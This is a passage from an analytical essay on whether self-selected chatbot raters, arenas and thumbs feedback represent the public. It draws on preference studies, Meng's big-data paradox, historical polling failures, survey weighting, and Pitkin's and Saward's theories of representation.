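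Chance also affects the models' ranks. Each group contributed between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, so the average model appeared in only about 130 to 190 of them. A win rate based on 130 comparisons has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points. The statistical model makes these estimates more stable by using data from all the groups, but some ranks would still differ between groups with identical tastes. The extra movement between age groups is probably real, though, because the ethnic and political groups were about as large and ranks moved only half as far between them.

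Taste may not fully explain why age groups ranked chatbots differently, because older and younger people may have asked about different things. The reason might not matter to a company choosing a chatbot for older customers. But a developer who recruited older people to judge answers to young people's questions might find less disagreement than HUMAINE did.

The statistical model also assumes that being over 55 has the same effect on preferences in every ethnic and political group. Petrova and colleagues checked a similar assumption for ties and found that particular combinations of characteristics accounted for 7 to 50 percent of the variation in tie rates. Some combinations were too rare to measure well, with only 26 observations from Black supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing party.

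All three authors work for Prolific, which sells access to research participants, so they have a commercial interest in showing that arenas with self-selected voters miss something. They have published their data, so others can check the result. Prolific's members are also self-selected, and its older members use the internet well enough to do paid studies. The team weighted the results to match the census, but weighting can't make those members resemble older people who never go online.

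### Reversals between groups

In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) used votes from HUMAINE and Arena to look for pairs of models on which groups disagreed about the winner. The only information about Arena voters was the language of their questions, so the team grouped them by language. They used 37,109 Arena votes on 23 models, cast between April and July 2025. About 26,000 were on questions in English, and the rest were on questions in Polish, Russian or Chinese.

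For the five pairs of models with the most disagreement, the team reported reversal rates of 42 to 47 percent. This is in effect the chance that two random votes on the same pair come from languages that preferred different models. If the languages that preferred the first model supplied a share *s* of the votes, the rate is 2*s*(1 − *s*), which cannot exceed 50 percent. In the most contested pair, English speakers preferred Claude Opus 4 and the other three language groups preferred Gemini 2.0 Flash. There were 54 votes in English and 32 in the other languages, which gives a rate of 47 percent.

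This calculation counts a narrow lead in a language as much as a large one, and the Chinese preference for Gemini rested on five votes. If two models were equally good and each of the four languages leaned toward one by chance, English would lean the opposite way from the other three one time in eight. With 253 possible pairs of models, some closely matched pairs would probably show this pattern by chance. The five pairs are also the most extreme ones, so their rates don't show how often languages disagree about a typical pair.

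Speakers of different languages can also prefer different models even when they have the same tastes, because a model may write worse Polish than English. Arena would still need votes from Polish speakers to detect that difference.

Khalaf and colleagues describe substantial disagreement between HUMAINE's ethnic groups and between its political groups, but they present it in a chart without giving rates. They did not compare age groups, where Petrova and colleagues had found the largest differences.

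The team also examined the maximal lottery, an alternative to ranking from earlier voting theory. It assigns each model a probability so that a model drawn at random is expected to win at least half its comparisons against any rival. When the team pooled the Arena votes, Gemini 2.5 Pro received all the probability, although it did less well in some languages than in others. The team's own proposal, the robust lottery, chooses the mix with the best result in its worst language, and this mix also included DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On votes held back for testing, mixes of this kind did better in the worst-served languages and slightly worse in the best-served ones. This is stronger evidence of a difference between languages than the reversal rates are, because a chance pattern would be unlikely to reappear in new votes.

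Gemini 2.5 Pro came first among both Arena's anonymous volunteers and HUMAINE's paid participants, which suggests that a clear favourite can stay first even when the voters are very different. However, the two studies compared somewhat different sets of models.

### Differences within and between countries

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested whether national differences in values lead people to prefer different answers. They surveyed nationally representative samples of 3,000 adults in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as a toast for a wedding or help with talking to one's mother, and chose among four short answers to each. One was the default answer from Meta's Llama model, and the team, most of whom worked at Meta, had selected the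 other three to express different values.

Most sets of answers varied along one of two dimensions that the political scientists Inglehart and Welzel found in the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular and rational values. The other runs from "survival" values (economic and physical security) to "self-expression" values (personal autonomy). If someone wrote "I'm struggling with a loss", for example, a traditional answer might be that faith can offer support, and a secular one that healing takes time.

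People in the same country differed widely in the answers they chose, but the two dimensions did not account for significant variation between countries. On everyday requests like these, a sample covering the full range of Americans might therefore represent Italians better than a narrow sample of Italians. The finding applies only to these two dimensions and to 60 requests that the participants did not write. The effects of language and country also can't be separated, because only India had two languages and participants there chose between them.

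Some of the variation within countries must be due to chance. Each person judged about 14 requests that varied along the two dimensions, or about seven on each if they were evenly divided. The team scored each choice as 0, 0.5 or 1 and averaged each person's scores. People choosing at random among the three prepared answers would have had averages mostly between 0.2 and 0.8. The main analysis also left out every choice of the default answer, which removed some of the evidence that people were content with it.

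Even a perfectly representative group of raters would have had little chance to express a preference for traditional answers, because the models rarely gave any. When Zhang and colleagues gave the survey's requests to 21 models in English, nearly all the answers leaned towards secular and self-expression values. Only 41 percent of participants had preferences within the models' range. On average, a set of four ordinary answers from one model included a traditional answer only 15 percent of the time. Asking the model for four answers that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60 percent.

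The team then collected a larger dataset, Community Alignment, with sets of more varied answers. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid raters in the same five countries, and about two-thirds are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged answers to each of 2,582 requests, so researchers can separate differences between raters from differences between requests. Raters also wrote their own requests, and *PLURAL* (2026) points out that the instructions told them to raise something important to them or related to their values. Those requests probably produce more disagreement than typical chatbot use.

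### Political questions

HUMAINE found only modest differences between political groups, but its participants mostly talked about subjects such as health, sport, technology and cooking. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 Americans about 20 contested issues, including abortion, gun control and immigration. They adapted questions from Reddit and had five companies' models answer them. They also had GPT write answers for each side of the issue, and a balanced answer with a paragraph for each side. Participants gave their positions on four issues and read one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. The table shows their average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

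| Answer | Conservative side of the issue | Liberal side of the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Written for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Written for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT's default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama's default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Gemini's default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Claude's default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok's default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

People on opposite sides disagreed sharply about one-sided answers and hardly at all about balanced ones. These averages let us estimate how lopsided a group of raters would have to be to change the winner. If a share *L* of the raters take the liberal side, the liberal answer's average approval is 0.47 + 0.28*L*, and the balanced answer's is 0.68 + 0.01*L*. The liberal answer overtakes the balanced one only when *L* exceeds 78 percent, and the conservative answer does so only when *L* falls below 22 percent, so a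 moderate political imbalance would leave the balanced answer in front.

When two answers have similar approval, a smaller imbalance among raters could change which one is preferred. Claude's default answers have higher average approval than GPT's until two-thirds of the raters are on the liberal side, after which GPT's have higher approval. The imbalance needed would also differ by issue. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 points lower for the balanced answer than for the conservative one. Across all issues, each side's approval was on average less than 10 points lower for the balanced answer than for its own side's answer.

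The result could be quite different if raters voted between two answers instead of approving or disapproving of one. Suppose all liberals slightly prefer the liberal answer to the balanced one, and all conservatives strongly prefer the balanced one. A vote doesn't record how strong a preference is, so the liberal answer would win even if only 51 percent of raters were liberal. Stray and colleagues did not ask participants to choose between answers, so their results can't show how often this would happen. But the results give a reason to expect political imbalance to matter more in an arena than in average approval scores.

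Balancing raters by party would not necessarily balance their opinions on each issue. Opinions on labour unions and the death penalty were only weakly related to the general divide between liberals and conservatives. Gottfried and colleagues found that Republicans and Democrats use chatbots at almost the same rate, but the users who rate answers might still lean heavily to one side of a particular issue.

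### How little a rater's background predicts

Average differences between groups may be a poor guide to any one person's preferences. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalysed 1,396 people's scores for 29,347 answers in PRISM, a dataset from late 2023 in which paid raters from many countries scored several models' answers to their own questions. Scores were related at least as strongly to an answer's length, formatting and refusal language as to measures of the qualities participants had said they wanted.

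Adding personal information improved predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what raters in general liked improved them by 1.11 points. *PRISM-X* (2026) invited back 530 of the same participants two years later. According to Chen and colleagues, it found that training a model on one person's preferences worked only marginally better than training it on everyone's.

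These results suggest that raters share many tastes, but they don't show that people want the same things. Chen and colleagues' analysis did not test age or country directly, because the personal information it used included ratings from a person's other conversations. Participants differed consistently in how much they cared about length, but half had six conversations or fewer, too few to measure one person's taste well. Zhang and colleagues also found that the answers in PRISM expressed similar values, so raters would have had little opportunity to disagree about values.

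People also sometimes score the same answer differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found 44 cases in PRISM in which someone rated an identical answer to the same question twice and gave scores 15 to 90 points apart. The search included only pairs that differed by at least 15 points, so it doesn't show how common such changes are. No information about a rater could predict the part of a score that changes from one occasion to the next.

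Research on other kinds of judgement shows that people's backgrounds can explain little of the overall variation and still matter in particular cases. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) analysed people's decisions about whether tweets were sexist. Differences between tweets accounted for 92 percent of the variation, leaving 8 percent for the raters' demographics and everything else. Yet compared with White raters, Black raters had 5.5 times the odds of calling a tweet sexist, and Latino raters had about half the odds.

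Both findings can be true because most tweets are easy to classify. If White raters call a tweet sexist 99 percent of the time, a group with 5.5 times the odds would do so 99.8 percent of the time. For a borderline tweet that White raters call sexist half the time, that group's figure would be 85 percent. Choosing between two answers is probably similar. Most people will reject a useless answer whatever their background, and group differences will matter more when both answers are acceptable.

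*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) compared language models' labels for texts with people's and found that the amount of disagreement about a text predicted whether a model would agree with a given person far better than that person's sex, race or education did. A company that recruited a more varied group but gave it only uncontroversial questions would probably learn little from the extra variety.

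### When an unrepresentative pool is likely to matter

None of these studies compared groups on coding or factual questions separately. Only 2.4 percent of HUMAINE's conversations were requests for technical assistance, so its age differences are weak evidence about programming. Khalaf and colleagues note that mathematics and coding often have objective standards of success. If one program runs correctly and another doesn't, a rater's age or politics shouldn't change which is better, but a rater who can't test the programs may choose the wrong one. A representative sample of the public would probably judge code less accurately than a group of programmers. For factual questions too, raters' knowledge should matter more than whether they resemble the population, although people may still differ over how long or technical an explanation should be.

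An unrepresentative pool of raters is also unlikely to mislead a company comparing a good chatbot with a much worse one, unless the missing people have very different needs. It is a more serious problem when chatbots are closely matched, as most are in the middle of a leaderboard. It could also matter when a company uses ratings to set a chatbot's usual tone and level of detail, because few chatbot users are older people and age divided raters most in HUMAINE.

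To get feedback on questions about politics, religion or family life, a company needs raters who hold the competing views and must show them answers that differ on those views. Matching the raters to the population by age and sex would not guarantee either. If the chatbot will work in several languages, the company also needs enough speakers of each language to judge the answers in it, since a chatbot could score well overall but perform poorly in one language, such as Polish.

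The group a company wants to serve may also differ from the public. A pension provider choosing a chatbot for customers over 55 would learn more from a few hundred of those customers than from a much larger representative sample of adults that included few of them.

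## Can large numbers or weighting correct for self-selection?

Collecting many more ratings does very little to correct for an unrepresentative set of raters if people still decide for themselves whether to rate. Weighting the ratings so that each group counts in proportion to its size can help a lot, but only if the people in each group who rate answers have much the same opinions as those who don't.

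### Why the number of ratings matters so little

Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the gap between the average in a sample and the average in the whole population. The work began when an agency asked whether it should put more trust in a survey of 5 percent of a population or in administrative records covering 80 percent of it. The formula is

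error = ρ × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ

Here *f* is the fraction of the population that responded, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much people's answers vary. For a yes-or-no question, σ is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the true share of yes answers, and it never exceeds 0.5. The correlation between whether people respond and what they answer is ρ. It is zero if satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to give ratings, and positive if satisfied users are more likely to.

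The formula follows from a little algebra. Let *R* be 1 for people who respond and 0 for everyone else, and let *G* be each person's answer, whether or not they give it. The sample average is the population average of *R* × *G* divided by *f*, the population average of *R*. Subtracting the population average of *G* leaves the covariance of *R* and *G* divided by *f*. That covariance is the correlation between *R* and *G* times their standard deviations, √(*f*(1 − *f*)) and σ, so dividing by *f* gives the formula. It holds however people came to respond, provided they gave their real opinions.

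The number of responses affects the error only through *f*, the fraction of the population that responds. A poll of 1,000 people can describe a large country because random selection keeps ρ close to zero, typically around 1/√*N* in a population of *N* people. Meng compares this to tasting soup, where one spoonful is enough for a pot of any size if the soup is well stirred. When people choose whether to respond, ρ can be larger because nothing keeps it near zero.

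The effective sample size is the size of a simple random sample that would have the same expected error. A random sample of *m* people typically has an error of about σ/√*m*. Setting this equal to the error in Meng's formula makes σ cancel out and gives

*m* = *f*/(1 − *f*) × 1/ρ²

If ρ is 0.05, which most researchers would call a weak correlation, responses from half the population give an estimate as accurate as a random sample of 400 would, and responses from 80 percent match a random sample of 1,600. Coverage can therefore help once a sample includes most of the population, but chatbot users rate at most about one answer in a hundred.

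Meng applied the formula to the 2016 American presidential election. A large survey suggested a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it to pollsters. At that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1 percent of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as answers from a random sample of 400. Treating the 2.3 million as a random sample would give a margin of error of 0.06 percentage points, when the real one would be about 5 points.

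Meng could estimate ρ only because the election results showed how people had voted. ρ can't be estimated from a sample alone, because everyone in the sample responded. A company therefore can't tell from its thumbs ratings alone how far they are from the opinions of all its users.

### An imaginary chatbot

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 percent of a chatbot's answers satisfy the people who asked for them, and that users rate 1.2 percent of the answers that satisfy them and 0.8 percent of the answers that don't. Ten million answers will then get 72,000 thumbs up and 32,000 thumbs down. Measured approval will be 69 percent, which is 9 points too high.

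In Meng's formula, *f* is 1.04 percent and ρ is only 0.019, but even that small correlation reduces the effective sample size to about 28. The company could expect an equally accurate estimate if it asked the recipients of about 28 randomly chosen answers whether they were satisfied. If it treated its 104,000 ratings as a random sample, it would claim a margin of error of 0.3 points. With a billion answers instead of ten million, the claimed margin would shrink to 0.03 points, but measured approval would still be 69 percent.

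A more prominent button wouldn't necessarily help. If it made everyone ten times as likely to rate, users would rate 12 percent of satisfying answers and 8 percent of the others, and approval would still be 69 percent. The error shrinks only if the two rates become proportionally closer. At 12 and 11 percent, approval would be 62 percent, and the ratings would be as accurate as a random sample of about 560 answers.

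Companies often care less about the exact approval rate than about whether a new version beats the old one. If people's rating habits stay the same, this comparison can still be accurate. A new version that satisfied 65 percent of users would get 74 percent approval, compared with 69 percent for the old one. But if the new version satisfied only 58 percent, and its flattery led people to rate more of the answers they liked (1.5 percent), its approval would be 72 percent. It would then score higher than the old version even though it satisfied fewer users.

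### Ten million postcards

The best-known failure of a huge self-selected sample came in 1936. The *Literary Digest*, an American magazine, had correctly predicted every presidential election since 1916, according to History Matters. It mailed about 10 million postcards asking people how they would vote, and nearly 2.4 million came back. Counting only the two main candidates, 57 percent of respondents chose the Republican Alf Landon and 43 percent chose President Franklin Roosevelt. Roosevelt won with 62.5 percent. By Meng's formula, one would expect an error that large from a random sample of about six voters.

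Lusinchi (2012), in *“President” Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, found that most of the poll's error came from differences between people who replied and people who didn't. Textbooks usually blame the mailing list, which came mostly from telephone directories and car registrations and so favoured the better-off. Lusinchi tested this explanation with a 1937 Gallup poll that had asked people whether they received a Digest postcard, whether they returned it and how they voted. After reweighting, 57 percent of the recipients favoured Roosevelt. The mailing list accounted for about 6 points of the nearly 20-point error, and differences in who replied accounted for the other 14. Almost a third of Landon's supporters returned their postcards, compared with a fifth of Roosevelt's.

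Landon's supporters were more likely to reply in every ownership group (car, telephone, both or neither), though the difference was statistically clear only among people who owned both. Reweighting the replies by car and telephone ownership would therefore have left much of the error. Lusinchi's split is approximate, because it relies on 764 people's memories, and far more of them claimed to have returned a postcard than really had. But it suggests that the magazine's forecast would still have been wrong with a thoroughly representative mailing list.

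The magazine's earlier successes had concealed the problem. *Taking the Next Step in Exploring the Literary Digest 1936 Poll* (Chance, Kerr and Palmer) shows that its 1928 poll overstated the Republican share by 5 points nationally, and overstated it in every state. The poll still picked the right winner because the election wasn't close.

### Two very large surveys of vaccination

Modern surveys can go wrong in the same way. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys with official counts of American adults who had received a first dose of a Covid vaccine.

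| Survey | Responses per round | Main characteristics used for weighting | Error by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 | Age, gender, state | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 | Age, sex, state, race, education, household size | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 | Age, gender, race, education, region, income, city or country, and sometimes party | 4.2 points |

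In April 2021, the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses estimated vaccination only as accurately as a random sample of fewer than ten people would. This comparison counts errors of every kind, including false answers. The two large surveys also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. Their rankings of the states barely agreed with the official ranking in March, but agreed much better by May. The bias therefore affected both trends and rankings, which are what people usually want from chatbot ratings.

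Weighting explains part of the difference between the surveys. People without a college degree were less likely to be vaccinated, and the Facebook survey had too few of them and did not weight by education. The Census survey weighted by education and race but still overestimated vaccination by more than ten percentage points. Bradley and colleagues suggest that both surveys may also have had too few rural people or an unrepresentative mix of political views.

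They then reweighted one round of the small Axios-Ipsos survey using only age and gender, much as the Facebook survey did. Its estimate was then 2 points too high, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey. So most of the small survey's advantage came from how it recruited people. Ipsos recruits by post from a list of home addresses and lends tablets to people who have no internet at home. Only 21 people in that round were in this offline group, but leaving them out would have raised the estimate by half a point.

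Small samples can also be inaccurate. Two of the three other small or medium-sized online surveys that Bradley and colleagues looked at also missed the official figure. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* examined 34 German surveys of vaccination and found a median error of 9.8 points among people aged 18 to 59. In India, according to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, a weighted online survey with about 25,000 responses was off by 37 points on average. A designed survey of about 2,700 people was much closer, but still off by 14 points.

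### The Xbox poll

The strongest case for weighting comes from a poll of Xbox game console users about the 2012 American presidential election, reported by Wang, Rothschild and colleagues (2015) in *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls*. Anyone on the platform could take part during the last 45 days of the campaign, and 345,858 people did. Men made up 93 percent of the sample but 47 percent of voters, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65 percent of the sample but 19 percent of voters. The unweighted answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost the election.

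The team corrected the sample with post-stratification, which divides people into groups, estimates opinion in each group, and averages the estimates, weighting each by the group's share of the target population. If group *j* has *N*ⱼ members in the population and an estimated opinion of *y*ⱼ, the result is the sum of *N*ⱼ × *y*ⱼ divided by the sum of *N*ⱼ. The weights don't depend on a group's share of the sample, so men need not count for more than their share of voters, even though they made up 93 percent of the sample.

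Wang and colleagues divided people into 176,256 groups, one for every combination of sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. There were about two participants per group on average, and many groups must have had none. So the researchers fitted a statistical model in which each characteristic shifts the chance of supporting Barack Obama, rather than just averaging the answers in each group. The model can estimate opinion among, say, older Black women with degrees in Ohio from the answers of people who share some of those characteristics. The researchers took the sizes of the groups from 2008 exit polls of 101,638 voters.

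On the day before the election, the corrected estimate of Obama's national share was 0.6 percentage points from the result, and the average error across the 50 states and Washington, DC, was 2.5 points. The sample was very unrepresentative, but the corrected estimates did as well as leading averages of conventional polls, so a self-selected pool can still be useful.

However, the team had unusually good data. It knew each person's party and previous vote, which strongly predict the next vote, and it had a very large survey that recorded the same characteristics for the target population. No comparable set of questions is known to predict which chatbot answers people like, and personal information hardly helped predict this in the PRISM ratings.

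The Xbox panel also shows how changes in who responds can look like changes of opinion. Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) adjusted the panel's results for party as well as demographics and found that much of the apparent movement in the race came from changes in the rates at which Democrats and Republicans responded. A similar change in who responds could explain part of the rise in Claude's approval.

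### What weighting needs

For weighting to work, the company must know the relevant characteristics of its raters and how common those characteristics are in the target population. It must have some raters in every group, or a model that can reliably estimate the opinions of groups with none. Within each group, the raters must have the same opinions, on average, as the people who don't rate.

In another invented example, half of a chatbot's users are young and half are old. It satisfies 70 percent of the young users and 40 percent of the old ones, so its true approval is 55 percent. Young people, however, make up 80 percent of the raters.

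| | Young approval | Old approval | Unweighted result | Weighted result | True approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters resemble others their age | 70% | 40% | 64% | 55% | 55% |
| Raters are more easily pleased | 80% | 55% | 75% | 67.5% | 55% |

Weighting removes the whole error in the first case, but leaves the result 12.5 points too high in the second. A company looking only at its ratings could not tell which case it was in, because the weighted raters match the users' ages exactly in both.

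Weighting also makes the result less precise, because it relies heavily on a few people. By the usual formula, given by Bradley and colleagues, *n* weighted responses are worth *n*/(1 + *CV*²) equally weighted ones, where *CV* is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their average. In the example, each old rater gets four times the weight of a young one, and 1,000 ratings are worth 640. If only 1 percent of the raters were old, 1,000 ratings would be worth about 40, because half the result would depend on ten people. If none were old, weighting could not correct for their absence.

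### Thumbs, arenas and recruited panels

These polls weren't about chatbots, so applying their lessons to chatbot ratings is an inference. Thumbs ratings meet some of the conditions for weighting quite well if the target population is the chatbot's own users. The company can learn more about users who never rate than most pollsters know about people who don't respond. It can find out the language, country and frequency of use of both raters and non-raters, and it has a stated age for some of them.

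But people may rate an answer because it was unusually good or bad, in which case raters differ from silent users within every group. If satisfied users in the earlier example were one and a half times as likely to rate as dissatisfied users in every country and age group, weighting by country and age would leave nearly all of the 9-point error. The company could look for signs of this problem in its records of what silent users do next. For example, if silent users rephrase their questions more often than raters of the same age and country, they are probably less satisfied.

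If the target is the adult public, thumbs ratings miss everyone who doesn't use the chatbot. A company could give older users more weight to make up for older non-users, but it would have to assume the two groups have the same tastes.

Outsiders can't weight an arena's votes by age or sex, because the published votes don't include that information. They can weight by the question's language or subject, which would help a developer who wanted to know how a model performs across languages. But this would still treat the Polish speakers who visit an arena as typical of Polish speakers in general.

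Even a tiny correlation between voting and preferring one model can decide which of two closely matched models wins in an arena. Suppose a country has 250 million adults, split evenly between those who would prefer model A and those who would prefer B. One million of them vote once each, and the correlation between voting and preferring A is 0.005, the size Meng found for Trump's supporters. Model A would then win about 54 percent of the votes. This would take only a slight difference in turnout, with 0.43 percent of A's supporters voting and 0.37 percent of B's. The usual margin of error for a million votes is 0.1 points, so A's lead would look conclusive.

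Recruited panels are the easiest to weight, because the recruiter can ask people about themselves and keep looking until every group has enough members. But weighting them assumes, as HUMAINE's census weighting does, that older people who take paid online studies resemble those who don't, which is doubtful. A panel that recruited by post and lent people devices, as Ipsos does, could include adults who have never used a chatbot and show them answers to judge. This would cost more per person, but the vaccination surveys suggest that a thousand such people could be more useful than hundreds of thousands of volunteers.

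### Cheaper remedies

A chatbot company can avoid much of the cost of a panel by picking answers at random and asking the people who received them for a rating. This is practical, since Google's AI Studio already occasionally asks users to choose between two answers. With random selection, habitual raters are no more likely to be asked than anyone else who uses the chatbot as much. If the company wanted heavy and light users to count equally, it could pick users at random instead of answers.

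People can still ignore the question, so the error depends heavily on how many respond. In the imaginary chatbot, a correlation of 0.019 between rating and being satisfied made approval 9 points too high when users rated 1 percent of answers. If half of those surveyed responded and the correlation stayed the same, the error would be less than 1 point. But the correlation might change. If 60 percent of satisfied people and 40 percent of dissatisfied people responded, approval would again be 69 percent.

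When the company asks people at random, it also knows how many didn't answer. If half respond and 62 percent of them approve, true approval must be between 31 percent (if everyone who stayed silent was dissatisfied) and 81 percent (if they were all satisfied). With a 90 percent response rate, the range narrows to between 56 and 66 percent. The same calculation for the imaginary chatbot's ordinary thumbs ratings gives a range from 0.7 to 99.7 percent. The company could narrow the range by paying a random sample of the people who ignored the question to answer it.

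Limiting each person's votes addresses a different problem, which is that some people vote far more often than others. The Xbox poll accepted one response a day from each person, and more than 30,000 people still took part at least five times. An arena could instead give every voter the same total weight. In the part of Arena's log where the busiest 1 percent of addresses cast 22 percent of the votes, this would cut their share to 1 percent. The arena would probably lose only a little precision, since a person's hundredth vote adds little information about what other people prefer.

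A per-person limit on feedback works only if the site can recognise the same person twice. IP addresses are poor identifiers, and requiring an account would put off some visitors. Even a perfect limit would correct only for differences in how much feedback people give, not for who chooses to give it.

An optional form asking for age, country, education and experience with chatbots would make weighting possible. Wang and colleagues asked people for personal details before their first poll, so that nobody could change their stated party to match their vote. A form before the first rating would have the same advantage, but it might drive people away, which is partly why France's public arena asks for no personal details. If only a fifth of raters filled in an optional form, weighting would rest on people who had selected themselves twice, once by rating and once by answering the form.

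The form also needs to ask about things that affect people's judgements. Age and sex are easy to ask about, but the Census survey shows that weighting by several standard characteristics can leave a large error. For chatbot ratings, it may be more useful to ask how often people use a chatbot and how much they know about the subject they asked about. For answers about politics, the form would have to ask about opinions on the issue itself.

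A company could test its weights by comparing the weighted thumbs ratings with the responses of a few hundred randomly chosen users, if most of those asked responded. If the two differed by ten points, having millions more thumbs ratings would be no reason to prefer them. The company could then use the random sample to help correct the thumbs ratings. Bradley and colleagues report that one American polling panel has adjusted its Covid surveys since June 2021 to match the official vaccination count. This guarantees the right answer about vaccination but not about anything else. A chatbot company that corrected its overall approval rate this way would still have to check separately whether its raters were typical in their taste for long answers or their tolerance of flattery.

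## Could self-selected raters ever speak for a public?

Even if a company corrected its ratings perfectly for who chooses to give them, it would learn only what the public likes. The public would still not have agreed to let those ratings decide how a chatbot behaves. Anyone who treats ratings as the voice of "users" or "the community" has to explain what gives the raters the right to speak for other people.

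Suppose a company tests two versions of a chatbot. When someone asks whether the law should let doctors help terminally ill patients die, one version argues that it should, and the other only sets out the case for each side. Among users who see both answers and choose between them, 60 percent prefer the version that takes a side. Does this entitle the company to give that version to everyone?

### Pitkin's senses of representation

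Much of the modern debate goes back to *The Concept of Representation* (1967) by the political theorist Hanna Pitkin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* distinguishes four views of representation in her work. Formalistic representation concerns the arrangements by which someone becomes a representative (authorisation) and can be made to answer for what they do (accountability). Descriptive representation means resembling a group, and symbolic representation means standing for it, as a flag stands for a country. Pitkin preferred the fourth view, substantive representation, which she defined as "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them".

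A chatbot user who presses thumbs up has no authorisation to speak for anyone else. By accepting the terms of service, she lets the company use her own judgement, but she can't consent for her neighbours. She isn't accountable to them either, because they don't know who she is and can't replace her if they dislike what she has taught the chatbot. Protecting her privacy makes accountability harder, since a company that removes user IDs before training, as Anthropic does, may itself be unable to trace a rating to her.

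A rater could try to act for others. She might oppose assisted dying and still pick the answer that defends it, because she thinks most people would find it more helpful. But the button collects her own opinion of one answer. She also has no contact with the people she is trying to help, so she can't respond to them.

The remaining way raters could speak for a public is by resembling it, which only a group can do. Suppose the company drew 1,000 adults at random, nearly all of them replied, and 60 percent chose the version that takes a side. The company could then be confident that between 57 and 63 percent of all adults would choose the same. But the result wouldn't show whether those adults wanted the sample to settle the matter. Some of the majority may enjoy an opinionated answer themselves and still think a company shouldn't press that opinion on a whole country.

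Random selection helps to make a jury a cross-section of the community, but a jury can convict someone only because the law gives it that power, and citizens can change the law through the people they elect. A group of raters that perfectly matched the public would also be a cross-section, but it would have no such legal authority.

### The case for volunteers

Pitkin's list may be too demanding. In *The Representative Claim*, Saward (2006) objects that she takes the people represented as given, with interests that a representative only has to identify. He thinks representatives also make claims about what the people they speak for are like, and that representation consists of making these claims and having an audience accept or reject them.

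Saward's scheme has five parts. A maker puts forward a subject that stands for an object, the object is related to a referent, and the maker offers all this to an audience. When a member of parliament tells her constituents that she embodies their interests, she is both maker and subject. The constituency's interests, as she describes them, are the object, and the constituents are the audience. The referent is the actual constituency. Saward separates the object from the referent because her portrayal of the constituency is not the constituency itself, just as a Rembrandt self-portrait is not Rembrandt.

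Chatbot ratings fit this scheme quite well. The company is the maker, the raters are the subject, and "what people want from a chatbot" is the object. The referent is everyone who uses the chatbot or is affected by it, and the audience includes users, journalists and governments. Arena's chief executive made a claim of this kind when he described voting as a way to "represent people".

People can claim to represent others without being elected. Saward's examples include the anti-globalisation demonstrators in Genoa, who presented themselves to western governments as representatives of the oppressed. The political theorists Nadia Urbinati and Mark Warren discuss such people as self-authorised representatives. In a later essay, *Liminal representation*, Saward adds that self-appointed representation depends in some form on recognition by others.

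On this view, volunteers could speak for a public. Suppose several hundred people with terminal illnesses wrote rules for how a chatbot should discuss assisted dying, published them under their own names and invited other patients to object. If patients' groups on both sides endorsed the rules, the volunteers would have a better claim to speak for dying patients than a random sample of mostly healthy adults, even though nobody had elected the volunteers or chosen them at random.

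A person who presses thumbs up usually doesn't claim to speak for anyone else. The company claims that she does, perhaps without her knowledge. Saward's scheme includes claims made on another person's behalf, such as someone claiming that the singer Bono symbolises the needs of indebted countries. But Bono and the people in those countries can hear that claim and reject it.

The audience's ability to answer matters a great deal. Saward calls it "reading back", as when someone replies, "who are you to tell me what I want?" He cites the British election of 2005, in which the Conservative leader Michael Howard portrayed the public as deeply worried about immigration, but the vote largely didn't support that portrayal. Chatbot users seldom get to answer. They don't see the ratings and may never learn that ratings changed the answer about assisted dying, so their continued use of the product is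 weak evidence that they accept claims made in their name. Saward also warns that a claim to represent people can silence them. If a company announces that its users have spoken, a user who disagrees has to argue against "the users" as well as the company.

Saward's theory gives volunteers only limited support. He offers it as a way to understand representation and says it is more interpretive than normative. A company could win acceptance for a bad claim with good publicity. Acceptance counts for more if the people concerned know what someone is claiming on their behalf and can easily reject it.

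### When an open invitation is enough

Whether self-selection is a problem also depends on what the volunteers are there to do. Fung's *Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance* compares forms of public participation by who takes part, how they communicate and make decisions, and how their discussions affect policy or public action. Thumbs ratings are open to every user, involve no discussion, and affect the chatbot only in ways the company chooses.

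Feedback from self-selected raters is adequate for some purposes, such as finding faults. If a nurse reports that the chatbot has misdescribed the law on assisted dying in her country, the company needs to check the law, and it can do so without knowing what share of nurses agree with her or whether nurses are overrepresented among people who send comments. An open invitation may work better than a random sample for finding such faults, because people who know about one have a reason to come forward.

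Fung argues that "minipublics", forums in which groups of citizens discuss public questions, can contribute to public accountability, social justice, effective government and popular mobilisation, as well as to legitimacy. A forum of volunteers could similarly improve a chatbot without having any right to govern it. In a later review, however, Fung concludes that the effect of citizen participation on legitimacy is so far unclear, and that efforts to use it to increase social justice face the greatest obstacles.

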